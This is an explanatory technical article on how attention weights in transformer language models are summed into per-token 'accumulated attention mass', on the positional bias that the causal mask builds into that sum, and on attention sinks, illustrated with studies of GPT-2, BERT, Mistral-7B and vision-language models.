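# Reading transformer internals through accumulated attention: what it shows about how models group context

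## What an attention matrix records and how attention is added up

Almost all current large language models are transformers, neural networks that process text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Their characteristic component is attention, which computes a set of weights at every token over the tokens so far and uses them to mix information from earlier tokens into the current one. Anyone who runs an open model can read these weights and draw them as a grid. Researchers have done this for years to study how models handle grammar, names and long documents. Engineers use the same weights to save memory, by clearing the model's working store of tokens that have received little attention.

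Both groups often reduce the grid to a single number per token by adding up all the attention the token receives. These totals rise and fall along a text, and the high stretches often coincide with words, phrases or sentences. Some of that shape comes from the arithmetic of the sum, so the overlap alone doesn't show that the model groups its context in the same way. Judging the rest requires knowing how the model computes the weights and what the analyst did with them.

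### From tokens to attention weights

The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running vector at each position a residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its result back, so at any depth the stream equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers. A layer usually has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward part, which transforms each position by itself. The attention part has several heads that run in parallel, each with its own learned matrices. GPT-2 small, which Vig and Belinkov (2019) examined in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, has 12 layers of 12 heads, so it produces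 144 grids of attention weights for every text.

At each position a head computes three vectors from the residual stream: a query q, a key k and a value v. The query works like a search request, the key like the label on a file and the value like the file's contents. To score how well the token at position s matches the request from position t, the head takes the dot product of the query at t and the key at s (it multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the products). It then converts the scores into shares:

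A[t,s] = exp(q[t]·k[s] / √d) / Σ exp(q[t]·k[u] / √d), with the sum running over all positions u from 1 to t

A[t,s] is the attention weight from token t to token s, and d is the number of entries in the query vector. The softmax converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one for each token t. Dividing the dot products by √d keeps the scores moderate. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that large dot products can push the softmax early in training to a state where nearly all the weight is on one token.

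The sum stops at t because of the causal mask. A language model learns by predicting the next token, and without a mask it could read the token it is supposed to predict. The mask therefore sets A[t,s] to zero whenever s comes after t. *From Approximation to Emergence* calls the mask "a structural constraint, not a learned preference", a distinction that matters when attention is added up. Some older models, such as BERT, have no causal mask and attend in both directions.

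Because the weights must sum to one, a head has to assign all of its attention even when no earlier token is a useful match. Much of it then goes to attention sinks, tokens that receive a lot of attention although their content is of little use to the tokens attending to them. The weights are also relative, so a token's weight can rise because its own match improved or because another token's match got worse, and you can't tell which from the weight alone.

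Once it has the weights, the head mixes the values and multiplies the mixture by a last learned matrix, W_O:

output[t] = W_O · Σ A[t,s] v[s], with the sum running over all positions s from 1 to t

The head adds this vector to the residual stream at position t. Elhage and colleagues stress that the queries and keys determine which tokens the head moves information from, while the value and output matrices separately determine what it moves. An attention weight depends only on the queries and keys, so two tokens with a weight of 0.3 each can contribute vectors of very different size. For this reason, some researchers prefer value-weighted attention, which multiplies the weight by the size of the vector that the attended token contributes.

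The outputs of different heads also add up. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) writes the output of a whole attention layer as a double sum, over heads and over positions, of attention weight times transformed value. This partly justifies adding attention across heads. But the model adds vectors, which can cancel, so the sum of the attention weights, which are never negative, can keep growing even when the heads' outputs offset each other.

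In newer models, several query heads often share one set of keys and values, an arrangement that *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) describes alongside the standard one. Each query head still computes its own weights, so there is one attention matrix per query head, and there can be several times as many matrices as key-value sets.

### Rows and columns

For a text of n tokens, one head's attention weights form an n × n table. Row t holds the attention from the token at position t, and column s holds the attention to the token at position s. Some papers swap the two indices. With a causal mask, every entry above the diagonal is zero.

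Each row of an attention matrix is a probability distribution that shows where one token's attention goes. The attention may all fall on the previous token, for example, or be spread thinly over the whole text. Analysts often summarise this spread by the row's entropy, which is zero when one token gets all the weight and highest when every token gets the same weight.

A column has no such fixed total. Column s has n − s + 1 entries that can be nonzero, one for the token itself and one for each later token, and its sum can lie anywhere between almost zero and that number. The first column is an exception because its sum is always at least 1. The first token can attend only to itself, so its weight on itself is exactly 1 in every head of every causal model, whatever the text.

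Each of the n rows sums to 1, so the whole table sums to n and the average column sum is 1. Because the total is fixed, more attention to one token leaves less for the others. If one token receives 500 units in a text of 1,000 tokens, the other 999 average about half a unit each.

### Accumulated attention mass

The accumulated attention mass of a token is its column sum:

M[s] = Σ A[t,s], with the sum running over all positions t from s to n

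The quantity has several names. *DAC* (2025), a method for shortening prompts, uses "accumulated attention score" for the column sum in one head, then averages it over all heads and layers. In *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026) divide the column sum by n and call the result marginal attention. Because n is the same for every token, the division doesn't change their order.

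The mass of a span, a run of neighbouring tokens such as a phrase or a sentence, is the sum of the masses of its tokens. The smallest case is a single word split into several tokens. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019), where about 8 percent of the words in the data were split, sums the attention to a split word over its pieces and averages the attention from it, so that each word's outgoing attention still totals one. Averaging also means that a word in three pieces counts as one attending word rather than three, so the totals for every other word differ slightly from a plain sum over tokens.

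These definitions leave the analyst several choices to make before calculating a number, and different choices can reverse a ranking.

### The analyst's choices

The first choice is how to combine queries, the rows of the matrix. A sum or mean favours tokens that receive a little attention from many queries, while a maximum favours tokens that receive a lot from any one query. Han, Li and colleagues (2026) tested both on the same data in *InfoMem*. They gave a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a question, its correct answer and one of three passages: the original, which supports the answer, or one of two imitations in which another model had altered the crucial facts. They then measured whether attention from the answer's tokens to the passage could identify the original. Both scores used attention from the final layer, averaged over heads. For each answer token, one score summed the weights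 over the whole passage and the other took the largest weight. Both were then averaged over answer tokens.

Success was measured by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right passage always comes first. The summed score reached 0.588 and the maximum 0.792. Shuffling three passages at random would give about 0.61, so the summed attention did no better than chance. A likely reason is that the three passages shared their topic and structure, and the total share of attention going to a passage, rather than to the question or the first token, had little to do with which facts the passage contained. The single strongest weight was more likely to fall on the words that mattered. The result shows that whether a model "attends more" to a passage can depend on the formula used, but it comes from one layer of one small model and does not show that maxima are better in general.

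Heads and layers raise the same problem. Suppose one of GPT-2's 144 heads gives a token a weight of 0.9 and the other 143 give it 0.001. Its average is about 0.007, less than that of a second token to which every head gives 0.01. *DAC* takes the average, so it would rank the second token higher. *Speculative Prefill* (2025), which uses a small model to select the parts of a prompt that a larger one needs, instead takes the maximum over heads and layers, so that salient tokens stand out, and averages only over queries. Averaging has the practical advantage that the order of the steps doesn't change the result. The largest of several averages, however, generally differs from the average of several maxima, so a paper that uses a maximum has to state at which step it does so.

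A third option is to choose heads in advance. *Counting on Thinking* (2026) measures how much attention models give to letters they see in a game, and argues that averaging over all heads would mix this attention with attention that serves other functions. It ranks heads by their attention to the letters and keeps the smallest set that accounts for at least 90 percent of it. Choosing and measuring heads on the same data would be circular, since heads chosen for attending to letters will attend to letters. The paper therefore chooses the heads on one part of the conversations and measures them on another. This protects against picking heads by luck, but the result still describes a selected minority of the model's heads.

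When adding up attention to a span, the analyst has to decide whether to divide by the span's length. A sentence of 40 tokens with 8 percent of the attention has twice the mass of a five-token phrase with 4 percent, but the phrase receives four times as much per token. The undivided sum measures how much attention the span receives as a whole, while the per-token average shows whether its words stand out. It is useful to compare either number with what the span would receive if attention were spread evenly. Clark and colleagues did this for BERT's separator token, which occurs twice in segments of mostly 128 tokens. Even attention would give it about 1/64 of the total, but it received more than half of all attention in layers 6 to 10.

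Attention can be summed over queries at every position in the text, at the last few positions, in the tokens of an answer, or in tokens that the model generates afterwards. Maiorca and colleagues found that this choice can determine whether the total is useful. They used attention mass to set how many tokens each head should keep in memory. When they computed it from all positions as the model read the document normally, the resulting budgets consistently performed worse than an existing method with no fixed budget. When they computed it from a second pass in which the model repeats the document, the budgets outperformed that method on every model and setting they tried. To set the budgets, they also replaced the mean over queries with a maximum, reasoning that memory must keep a token if even one later query needs it.

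Excluding some of the attention is the last step and is easy to overlook. Vig and Belinkov left out attention to the first token, which received 57 percent of all attention on average in GPT-2. The rows then no longer sum to one. A query that put 97 percent of its weight on the first token contributes little to the total unless the analyst rescales each row to one, which makes the remaining 3 percent count as much as another query's full attention. Vig and Belinkov mostly left the rows unscaled, but they rescaled them to measure entropy, after dropping every query that gave the first token more than 90 percent of its attention. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) describes a training method that weights the words of a response by the attention they receive. The method keeps only the attention inside the response, rescales it to one, and resets the response's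 first few tokens to the average because they attract attention without being important.

A recent census shows why a paper should report how it measured attention alongside the result. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) pooled all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B over 102,400 queries, taken from windows of 2,048 tokens in four novels. Content words 65 or more tokens back received 18.4 percent of the attention left after removing the sinks. Oskin defines sinks broadly, as the beginning-of-sequence token, the first 64 positions, newlines, and any token taking more than 5 percent of the window's attention. They hold about 60 percent of the raw total, so distant content received roughly 7 percent of all attention. Readers can do this conversion because Oskin reports the sinks separately, but many papers give only one of the two numbers.

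### The bias that the causal mask builds in

Early tokens collect more attention than late ones even when attention is spread evenly, a more basic problem that none of the choices so far addresses. Suppose each token in a five-token sequence spreads its attention evenly over itself and everything before it, so that A[t,s] = 1/t. The first five rows of the table show the resulting attention matrix.

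| | token 1 | token 2 | token 3 | token 4 | token 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| attention from token 1 | 1.00 | – | – | – | – |
| attention from token 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | – | – | – |
| attention from token 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | – | – |
| attention from token 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | – |
| attention from token 5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| column sum | 2.28 | 1.28 | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
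| divided by number of eligible queries | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| divided by uniform expectation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first token gets more than eleven times as much attention as the last, although no row gives it a larger share than the other tokens that row covers. First, five queries can reach the first token but only one can reach the last. In general, as *VidLaDA* (2026) notes, n − s + 1 queries can reach position s. Second, early rows have fewer entries, so each entry is larger. Token 2 divides its one unit of attention between two tokens, while token 5 divides its unit among five.

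Every model begins training with roughly even attention under the mask, as in this example. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, points out that queries and keys are unrelated in an untrained model, so their dot products are close to zero and the softmax returns almost exactly this matrix. Rotary position encoding, the common method of marking word order, does not change that.

Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) prove the general statement in *AhaKV*. They assume that the entries of queries and keys are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance one, so all permitted entries in a row of the attention matrix have the same expected value. Every row that can reach both a token and its right-hand neighbour therefore gives them the same attention on average, and these terms cancel when the two column sums are compared. The left token's own row is the only one that reaches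 it but not its neighbour, and that entry is positive, so the expected column sum falls from each token to the next. They also observed the effect in a trained model, LLaMA-2, using the scores of H2O, a 2023 method that deletes the tokens with the lowest accumulated attention. In a text of 3,600 tokens, H2O disproportionately deleted tokens beyond position 1,500.

If attention is even, the expected column sum at position s is exactly H(n) − H(s − 1), where n is the length of the text and H(n) is the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. *How Does Attention Help?* (2026) derives a similar formula for a mask that also stops a token from attending to itself, and divides the sums by the length of the text. The formula shows how the bias grows with length. In a text of 2,048 tokens, the expected sum is 8.2 for the first token, 0.69 for a token in the middle and 0.0005 for the last. The first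 64 positions make up 3 percent of the text and receive 14 percent of the mass. Tokens in roughly the first 37 percent of the text have an expected sum above the average of 1 because of their position alone.

### Corrections and their costs

The most obvious remedy is to divide each column sum by the number of queries that could contribute to it. *When Does Value-Aware KV Eviction Help?* (2026) writes this as dividing by T − i, the length of the text minus the position. This only partly helps. In the five-token example, the first token still has 0.46 against 0.20 for the last, because the division doesn't correct for early rows being short. The remaining ratio between the first and last tokens is always H(n), which is 2.3 for five tokens and 8.2 for 2,048.

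Dividing by the uniform expectation, H(n) − H(s − 1), removes both effects, and every token in the example comes out at 1. A value of 3 then means that a token receives three times the attention it would get at that position if attention were uniform. The correction is less reliable near the end of the text, where the expectation is tiny and rests on few rows. If the last of 2,048 tokens attends to itself with an unremarkable weight of 0.1, its corrected score is about 205. It is safer to leave out the final stretch, or at least to treat its scores with caution.

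Another approach, used by Gu and colleagues, is to sum over only the most recent r queries, so that every token before that window has the same number of terms, from rows of nearly equal length. In the example, summing only rows 4 and 5 gives tokens 1 to 4 exactly 0.45 each. But the window introduces a bias toward the end of the prompt. *Coverage-Driven KV Cache Eviction for Efficient and Improved Inference of LLM* (2026) reports that SnapKV, a 2024 method that scores tokens by the attention of the last queries in the prompt, keeps mostly tokens from the end. The paper includes a multiple-choice prompt in which the correct answer, the first option, received very little attention while the final few tokens received a great deal in all layers. This bias arises because real heads attend heavily to nearby tokens, and the tokens nearest the last queries are at the end of the prompt. It is not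 caused by the mask.

Chari and Van Durme (2025) add in *Compactor* that a window of final tokens works well if it contains the question to be answered, but that otherwise there is no reason to think it more informative than any other window. They drop the causal mask when scoring, so each query can match every key, including later ones, and under even attention every column sums to 1. The resulting weights are hypothetical, because the model never attends forward when it runs. An unmasked column sum therefore measures how well a key matches queries in general, rather than how much attention the key received. The full unmasked table also takes a lot of computation for long texts, so they cut the text into blocks and score each block separately.

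All of these methods assume that even attention is the neutral state. Trained models have further positional biases, which can also be estimated from data and removed. In models that read images together with text, *Attention Debiasing for Token Pruning in Vision Language Models* (2025) reports that later parts of the image consistently receive more attention, the reverse of the mask's effect. The paper fits an exponential curve to the average trend and divides by it. Maiorca and colleagues divide each document into 50 position bins and subtract the average for each bin. Empirical corrections like these are the most thorough, but they can remove too much. If the start of a document attracts attention because titles and topic sentences are informative, the correction removes that effect along with the artefact. This does little harm when comparing tokens at similar positions, but it means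 the corrected scores can't be used to test whether a model pays special attention to the start of a document.

### Three meanings of "grouping"

Saying that a model "groups" certain tokens can refer to any of three patterns in the attention matrix, and accumulated attention gives direct evidence about only one of them.

When the tokens in a span attend to one another, the matrix has a dense block along the diagonal. With a causal mask the block becomes a triangle, because only the later tokens in the span can attend to the earlier ones. Some of BERT's heads behave this way for pairs of words. In one head, Clark and colleagues found that a determiner such as "the" attended most to its noun in 94.3 percent of cases. Under a causal mask, phrases near the beginning of a text also look more strongly grouped for no linguistic reason. If each token spreads its attention evenly over the tokens it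 can see, the last token of a five-token phrase at positions 6 to 10 gives half of its attention to the phrase, while the last token of the same phrase at positions 996 to 1,000 gives it half a percent.

Tokens that attend to the same target have similar rows, whether or not they attend to each other. For instance, several words that depend on one verb can all attend to that verb. But a shared target does not always mean that the tokens are related. In one BERT head, direct objects attend to their verbs, while words that are not nouns mostly attend to the separator token. Clark and colleagues read this as the head doing nothing when its function does not apply. The words that attend to the separator have in common only that they are not objects of a verb.

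In the remaining case, tokens receive similar amounts of attention. A plot of accumulated mass shows them as neighbouring tokens at a similar height, with a drop on either side. This is the weakest of the three patterns because the column sum discards where the attention came from. For example, one token might get 0.5 from each of two queries in the next sentence, while the token beside it gets 0.5 from each of two queries a page later. Their masses are equal, but no query attends to both.

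Similar heights can also arise without any grouping. Under even attention, the expected masses of positions s and s + 1 differ by only 1/s, which is a thousandth at position 1,000, so long stretches of the plot are nearly flat by default. Some methods also smooth the scores. Chari and Van Durme average each token's score with those of its neighbours before deciding which tokens to keep, and Gu and colleagues do the same to avoid fragmenting the text too much. The surviving tokens then come in contiguous runs partly because of the averaging, so it helps to check the unsmoothed scores before reading phrases off such a plot.

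### Terms for judging a reading

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) calls an explanation of a model's output plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process. A plausible explanation can be unfaithful. In the paper's example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with reasons that sound right but played no part in the prediction. A map of attention mass is plausible if it matches a reader's idea of which phrases are important. Faithfulness is harder to establish because nobody can observe the reasoning process directly, so researchers rely on indirect tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these tests rest on different assumptions and that their results can vary between tasks and models.

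The most common test is ablation, which means removing or neutralising a token, weight or head and measuring how the output changes. Researchers can neutralise a head by setting its output to zero, but zero is an arbitrary value for the model, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) observes. They can instead substitute the head's average output or its output on a different text. The result also depends on where the head is zeroed. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares zeroing a head before the output matrix mixes the heads together with zeroing the corresponding numbers afterwards, which is an easy programming mistake. On a copying task, the results of the two methods were nearly uncorrelated (0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

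Researchers mostly compare two ways of scoring tokens by rank correlation, usually Spearman's. It replaces each score with its rank and measures how well the two orders agree, from 1 (identical) through 0 (unrelated) to −1 (reversed). This suits attention mass because a few tokens hold so much of it that an ordinary correlation would reflect little else. However, rank correlation doesn't remove the effect of position. If attention is perfectly even, two unrelated texts of equal length have column sums in the same order, so their rank correlation is exactly 1. Maiorca and colleagues therefore subtract the positional averages before comparing scores. Across 67 language models and 850 documents, they found that a model's adjusted token scores correlate at 0.87 with the average of the other models on the same document, and at 0.02 with their average on a different document.

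## Where attention mass goes in a language model

In most trained language models, the first token of a text receives far more attention than any other, whatever that token is. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023), which named the phenomenon, measured how much attention the last token of a 4,096-token text gives to the first. The share was often more than half, except in the two bottom layers. If attention were spread evenly, the first token would receive 1/4,096 of it, or about 0.02 percent, so the causal mask's bias toward early positions explains almost none of the first token's share.

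Researchers made this finding in 2023 while trying to run models efficiently on endless streams of text by keeping only recent tokens in memory (Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin, 2026, *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*). Predictions collapsed as soon as the first few tokens dropped out, and keeping just four of them restored performance. Those tokens carried almost no meaning, so the model must have depended on them for something else.

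### Why heads put weight on a harmless token

The usual explanation for sink tokens is that a head's attention weights must sum to one, even when no earlier token matches the query. If all the scores are equally low, the softmax spreads the weight evenly, and the head adds an average of all the tokens so far to the residual stream. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, describes sink tokens as a reservoir for this surplus attention. A sink token can absorb the surplus harmlessly if its value vector is close to zero, because even a large weight on it then adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

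Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, found such near-zero values for the first token in several models, and setting them to exactly zero cost hardly any performance. The first token's term therefore drops out of the head's sum, which leaves

Σ A[t,s] v[s] ≈ (1 − A[t,1]) · Σ Ã[t,s] v[s], where Ã[t,s] = A[t,s] / (1 − A[t,1])

Both sums now matter only for positions 2 to t. The sum on the right is the mixture of values the head would deliver without the first token, and the factor in front scales that mixture. A head that gives the first token a weight of 0.95 adds its mixture at a twentieth of full strength. Each head computes its own weights for each query, so it can contribute strongly for one query and very little for the next. The weight on the sink therefore shows how little the head contributed at that position.

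### How the first token becomes a sink

*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token's vector in the residual stream is much longer than those of other tokens, while its keys and values are much shorter. The first token still receives more attention than other tokens, even though short keys tend to produce small dot products, because its key points in nearly the same direction as the queries of later tokens.

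Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how attention sinks form in Llama and Qwen models. One or two early feed-forward blocks write enormous numbers, known as massive activations, into a few entries of the first token's vector. Later layers only add to the residual stream, so the numbers stay there until a block near the end cancels them. Before each attention step, the model rescales every vector to a fixed length. In the first token's vector, the few huge entries account for nearly all of that length, so the other entries shrink to almost zero. The rescaled vector is therefore practically the same for every text, and each head computes a nearly constant key from it. Heads whose queries lie close to that key become sink heads.

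Whether a token triggers massive activations depends more on its position than on which token it is. In seven Llama and Qwen models, more than 98 percent of the vocabulary triggered them when placed first, and the same tokens rarely did so elsewhere. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) notes that the first token never receives information from other tokens. Each attention layer therefore applies one fixed linear map to it, and in the early layers this map moves the token's vector toward the direction that the feed-forward block amplifies. A few later tokens can acquire the same properties. In Mistral-7B, Oskin found that the beginning-of-sequence token's residual vector at layer 2 was 614 times as long as the median token's, and the first newline's was 712 times as long, while later newlines were ordinary.

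### What makes training produce sinks

Researchers disagree about which part of this chain is the cause. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) argues that sinks are caused by massive activations, which collapse the first token's representation, and are not an artefact of the softmax. Its evidence is that sinks appear in the layers after the massive activations begin, and that intervening on those activations weakens the sink but doesn't eliminate it.

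Sun and colleagues tested this more rigorously by training 7-billion-parameter models from scratch and changing one design choice at a time. They report the sink ratio, roughly the share of heads whose attention to the first token exceeds a set threshold. An extra normalisation step after each block reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 520 but lowered the sink ratio only from 46.0 to 44.7 percent. When they replaced the normalisation with a bounded function applied to each entry separately, the largest activation fell to 153 and the sink ratio rose to 61.0 percent. Evidently, standard models form sinks through massive activations, but sinks can form another way when those activations are suppressed.

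Adding a gate, a learned multiplier between 0 and 1 on the attention output, did remove the sinks. With one gate per head, computed from the current token's representation, the sink ratio fell to 6.4 percent. With a separate gate for every entry of the output, it fell to 4.5 percent. Gates that learned a fixed value left it at 41 to 44 percent. This is good evidence for the volume-control account, because the sink disappears only when the model has another way to turn individual heads down depending on the input.

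The training task also affects attention sinks. When Sun and colleagues computed the training loss only at positions beyond the first 1,024, the sink ratio dropped to 13.0 percent, and with a cutoff of 2,048, it dropped to 1.2 percent. They conclude that sinks mainly help short-range attention heads ignore distant context. Rizwan and colleagues also removed almost all of the sink by changing only the training objective, though in models of about one million parameters.

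Other accounts are compatible with these results. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) derives sinks from gradient training, which pushes softmax outputs to concentrate on a single entry. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) argues that sinks are useful to the model and reports that context length, depth and the packing of training data influence them. The literature review in *BOS Summary* (2026) cites work arguing that the sink encodes global information that shapes the output. That is hard to reconcile with Fu and colleagues' zeroed values, at least for the text models they tested, although the sink does behave this way in some models that also process images.

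### A census of Mistral-7B

Sinks hold so much of the mass that the rest is hard to see in a plot. Oskin's census of Mistral-7B, introduced above, gives the fullest breakdown. For every head and every query in the four novels, it excluded the sinks and divided the remaining mass among twelve operations, according to the attended token's position relative to the query. Because the published shares exclude sinks, the last column of the table converts them to shares of all attention.

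| Where the attention lands | Share without sinks | Share of all attention |
|---|---|---|
| the query's own token | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| the previous token | 8.1% | 3.3% |
| 2–8 tokens back | 18.1% | 7.3% |
| 9–16 tokens back | 6.4% | 2.6% |
| 17–64 tokens back | 12.7% | 5.1% |
| content tokens 65 or more back | 18.4% | 7.4% |
| the token after the last occurrence of the current token or a similar internal state | 3.4% | 1.4% |
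| an earlier occurrence of the current token | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| the token before that occurrence | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| the start of a sentence or paragraph | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| numbers and format tokens | 3.2% | 1.3% |
| the matching quotation mark or bracket | 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| none of these: function tokens 65 or more back | 17.3% | 7.0% |
| sinks | – | 59.8% |

About half of the non-sink attention mass goes to tokens within 64 positions of the query. For a query in the middle of a window, those tokens are about 6 percent of the available context. Distant content tokens get less than a fifth of the non-sink mass, and distant function tokens, such as commas and articles, get nearly as much despite having little content of their own. These proportions hardly change with depth. In every group of layers, local tokens get 48 to 57 percent and distant content tokens get 18 to 19 percent. The sink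 share varies much more, from 84 percent at layer 2 down to 35 to 39 percent at layers 0 and 13.

Oskin's census is a good guide to where ordinary attention goes, but not to how much goes to boundary tokens. It finds that only 2.5 percent goes to sentence and paragraph starts. Oskin counts every newline as a sink, so this figure leaves out any attention that marks a paragraph break by its newline. The census also excludes any token with more than 5 percent of a window's mass, which could remove a name or phrase that many queries really use.

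Most attention heads mix several operations. The median head's largest operation holds 23 percent of its non-sink attention mass, and by this measure Oskin classes one head as near-pure, 18 as mixed and 1,005 as diffuse. The largest operation is distant content for 490 heads, the previous token for 214 and the band 17 to 64 tokens back for 208. Heads look more specialised when the operations are merged into four families, and 191 of them are then nearly pure local readers. A label such as "previous-token head" usually describes the largest part of a mixture, and how large that part seems depends on how finely the analyst divides the positions.

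Attention heads seldom put nearly all their weight on sinks. Oskin counts a head as abstaining on a query when at least 90 percent of its weight is on sinks. The median head does this for only 3.8 percent of queries, though a quarter of heads do it for more than 22.6 percent. Most of the sink mass must therefore come from heads that put some of their weight on sinks, but less than 90 percent.

Oskin also tested whether it matters that this mass sits on sinks, by comparing the damage from spreading a head's sink mass evenly over the 64 most recent tokens with the damage from zeroing the head altogether. Spreading the mass did more harm. Suppose a head puts 0.8 of its attention on the sink and 0.2 on a useful word. Zeroing the head loses the word's contribution, while spreading keeps it but adds the average of 64 nearby values with four times as much weight, and those values are not close to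 zero. So the sink mass was not attention to nearby tokens that happened to land on the sink. Oskin ran the test only at layers 0 and 8, and the test doesn't show whether the sink's own value contributes a little.

### Heads that copy from far back

A large share of attention doesn't imply a large contribution to the prediction. Oskin tested this by turning attention into simple rules for guessing the next token, adding each rule to a fixed forecaster based on word statistics, and counting how many more of the model's top predictions the combination matched. Rules built from attention to the current token, the previous token or the band 9 to 16 tokens back added at most 0.08 percentage points, though local attention still gathers information that later layers use. Rules built from attention to distant function tokens added 0.14 points or less, below every control that ignored attention, and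 Oskin concludes that attention to these tokens behaves like sink mass.

The exception was a group of 16 heads that attend to distant content, specifically an earlier occurrence of the current token. The rule copies whatever followed that occurrence. This rule added 1.56 and 1.60 points on the two halves of the novels, with the heads for each half chosen using the other. Thirteen of the 16 heads were selected both times, all in layers 15 to 22. Oskin identifies them with the retrieval heads that earlier work had found by planting facts in long documents.

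Copying from the most recent occurrence without using attention gained only 0.59 and 0.74 points, and the best rule based on text alone reached 0.96. The heads often pick an occurrence with different words before it. For example, they complete "said the" from "said my convict to the [sergeant]" hundreds of tokens earlier. More important for accumulated attention, letting the sum over all 1,024 heads choose the occurrence gained 0.77 and 0.38 points even with the sinks removed, half or less of what the 16 heads achieved. The sum obscures the most predictive choices because it includes much more attention from other heads. Oskin did not ablate the heads, so these figures measure what their attention predicts, not what the model would lose without them.

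Longer repeated phrases also attract more attention. A token that follows a one-token match with the current text gets 1.7 times a head's average attention at that distance, compared with 3.8 times after a two-token match and 4.6 times after a match of three or more. Position can't explain these differences because the comparison is made at equal distance. This is a form of sensitivity to multi-word units, but it depends on exact repetition. In a separate test with planted facts, models found a passage 32,000 or more tokens back when the question used the passage's key word, but in at most 16 percent of cases when the question only described it.

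### What removing the sink does to a heat map

In a plot of raw weights, the sink is one bright column and the rest is almost black, so analysts tend to delete the column and rescale each row to sum to one. *Opening the Black Box* (2023) did this with BERT's special tokens to bring out subtler patterns. The rescaled weights are the Ã[t,s] in Fu and colleagues' formula, without the factor in front. Rescaling can reverse the order of weights from different queries. Suppose one query gives the sink 0.98 and a word 0.02, while another gives the sink 0.2 and a different word 0.4. After rescaling, the first word's weight is 1.0 and the second's is 0.5, even though the first was originally a twentieth of the second.

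Rescaling shows only how a head divides the attention that remains once the column is removed. This is useful for studying which words a head prefers, but to add up how much each word contributes, it is better to delete the column and leave the other weights as they are. *LLM as Effective Streaming Processor* (2025) goes further in its plots, rescaling every column so that its smallest entry becomes 0 and its largest 1. This makes the pattern within a column visible, but columns can no longer be compared by brightness.

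*Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (Mutisya and Mugane, 2026) shows how much a summary statistic of attention can change depending on which tokens are counted. Mutisya and Mugane studied NLLB-200, a translation model whose decoder attends to the source sentence, and found that content tokens received only 9 to 17 percent of this attention across four African languages. The end-of-sentence marker took most of the rest. They measured evenness as the cosine similarity between a sentence's average attention and a uniform distribution. With the true translation as the decoder's input, evenness rose from 36.7 to 70.7 percent after they removed language tags, punctuation and special tokens and rescaled the remainder. When the model generated its own translation, evenness rose from 28.7 to 53.8 percent, so the gap between the two conditions grew from 8.0 to 16.9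 points. They regard the filtered figures as correct, but those figures describe only the small part of the attention that reaches content, and deleting a token that holds most of the mass will make nearly any distribution look more even.

The analyst also chooses which tokens to exclude. In Oskin's census, if distant function tokens are also treated as sinks, as their behaviour would justify, the share of distant content rises from 18 to 22 percent and the share of local attention from 52 to 63 percent. Counting those tokens as an operation instead raises the number of mixed heads from 18 to 91. None of these figures is wrong, but comparing two papers means little unless both exclude the same tokens.

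The cleaned map shows attention in a model that still has its sink, with the remaining weights rescaled. For a single head with unchanged inputs, deleting the sink's key from the softmax would produce exactly the same weights. But the 2023 streaming experiments showed that models break down when the sink is removed, so the map does not show how a whole model would behave without it.

Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, removed sinks inside vision-language models, which read image patches as tokens along with text. In seven of ten such models, a few image tokens took between a quarter and four fifths of the attention to the image, whatever the question. The keys of these tokens pointed in the same direction as the key of the text sink, so the researchers removed that component. In InternVL3.5-8B, the most attended image token was never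 on the object in question before the edit. Afterward it was there in 72 percent of cases, yet the model gave the same answer as before 94 percent of the time. The freed attention went to the text sink, whose share rose from 44 to 65 percent, rather than to the object. *VisiPruner* (2025) reports the same shift in an example where the image sinks were deleted outright, with the text sinks picking up about 95 percent of the weight.

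Gemma-4 was the exception. Most of its layers attend only within a sliding window, so question tokens often can't attend to the text sink, and image tokens take its place. Those image tokens have value vectors of ordinary size and dominate the output of their layers, so the model does use them. High attention alone is therefore not enough reason to delete a column. Fu and colleagues suggest looking for tokens that combine high attention with a small value vector.

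### Gated attention and learned sinks

Several recent models have a built-in replacement for the first-token sink. OpenAI's GPT-OSS adds a learned number to the softmax denominator of each head. This number takes attention weight away from the real tokens but has no value vector, so the weight it takes adds nothing to the head's output. Qwen3-Next, Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 use gated attention, which multiplies each head's output by a factor computed from the current token.

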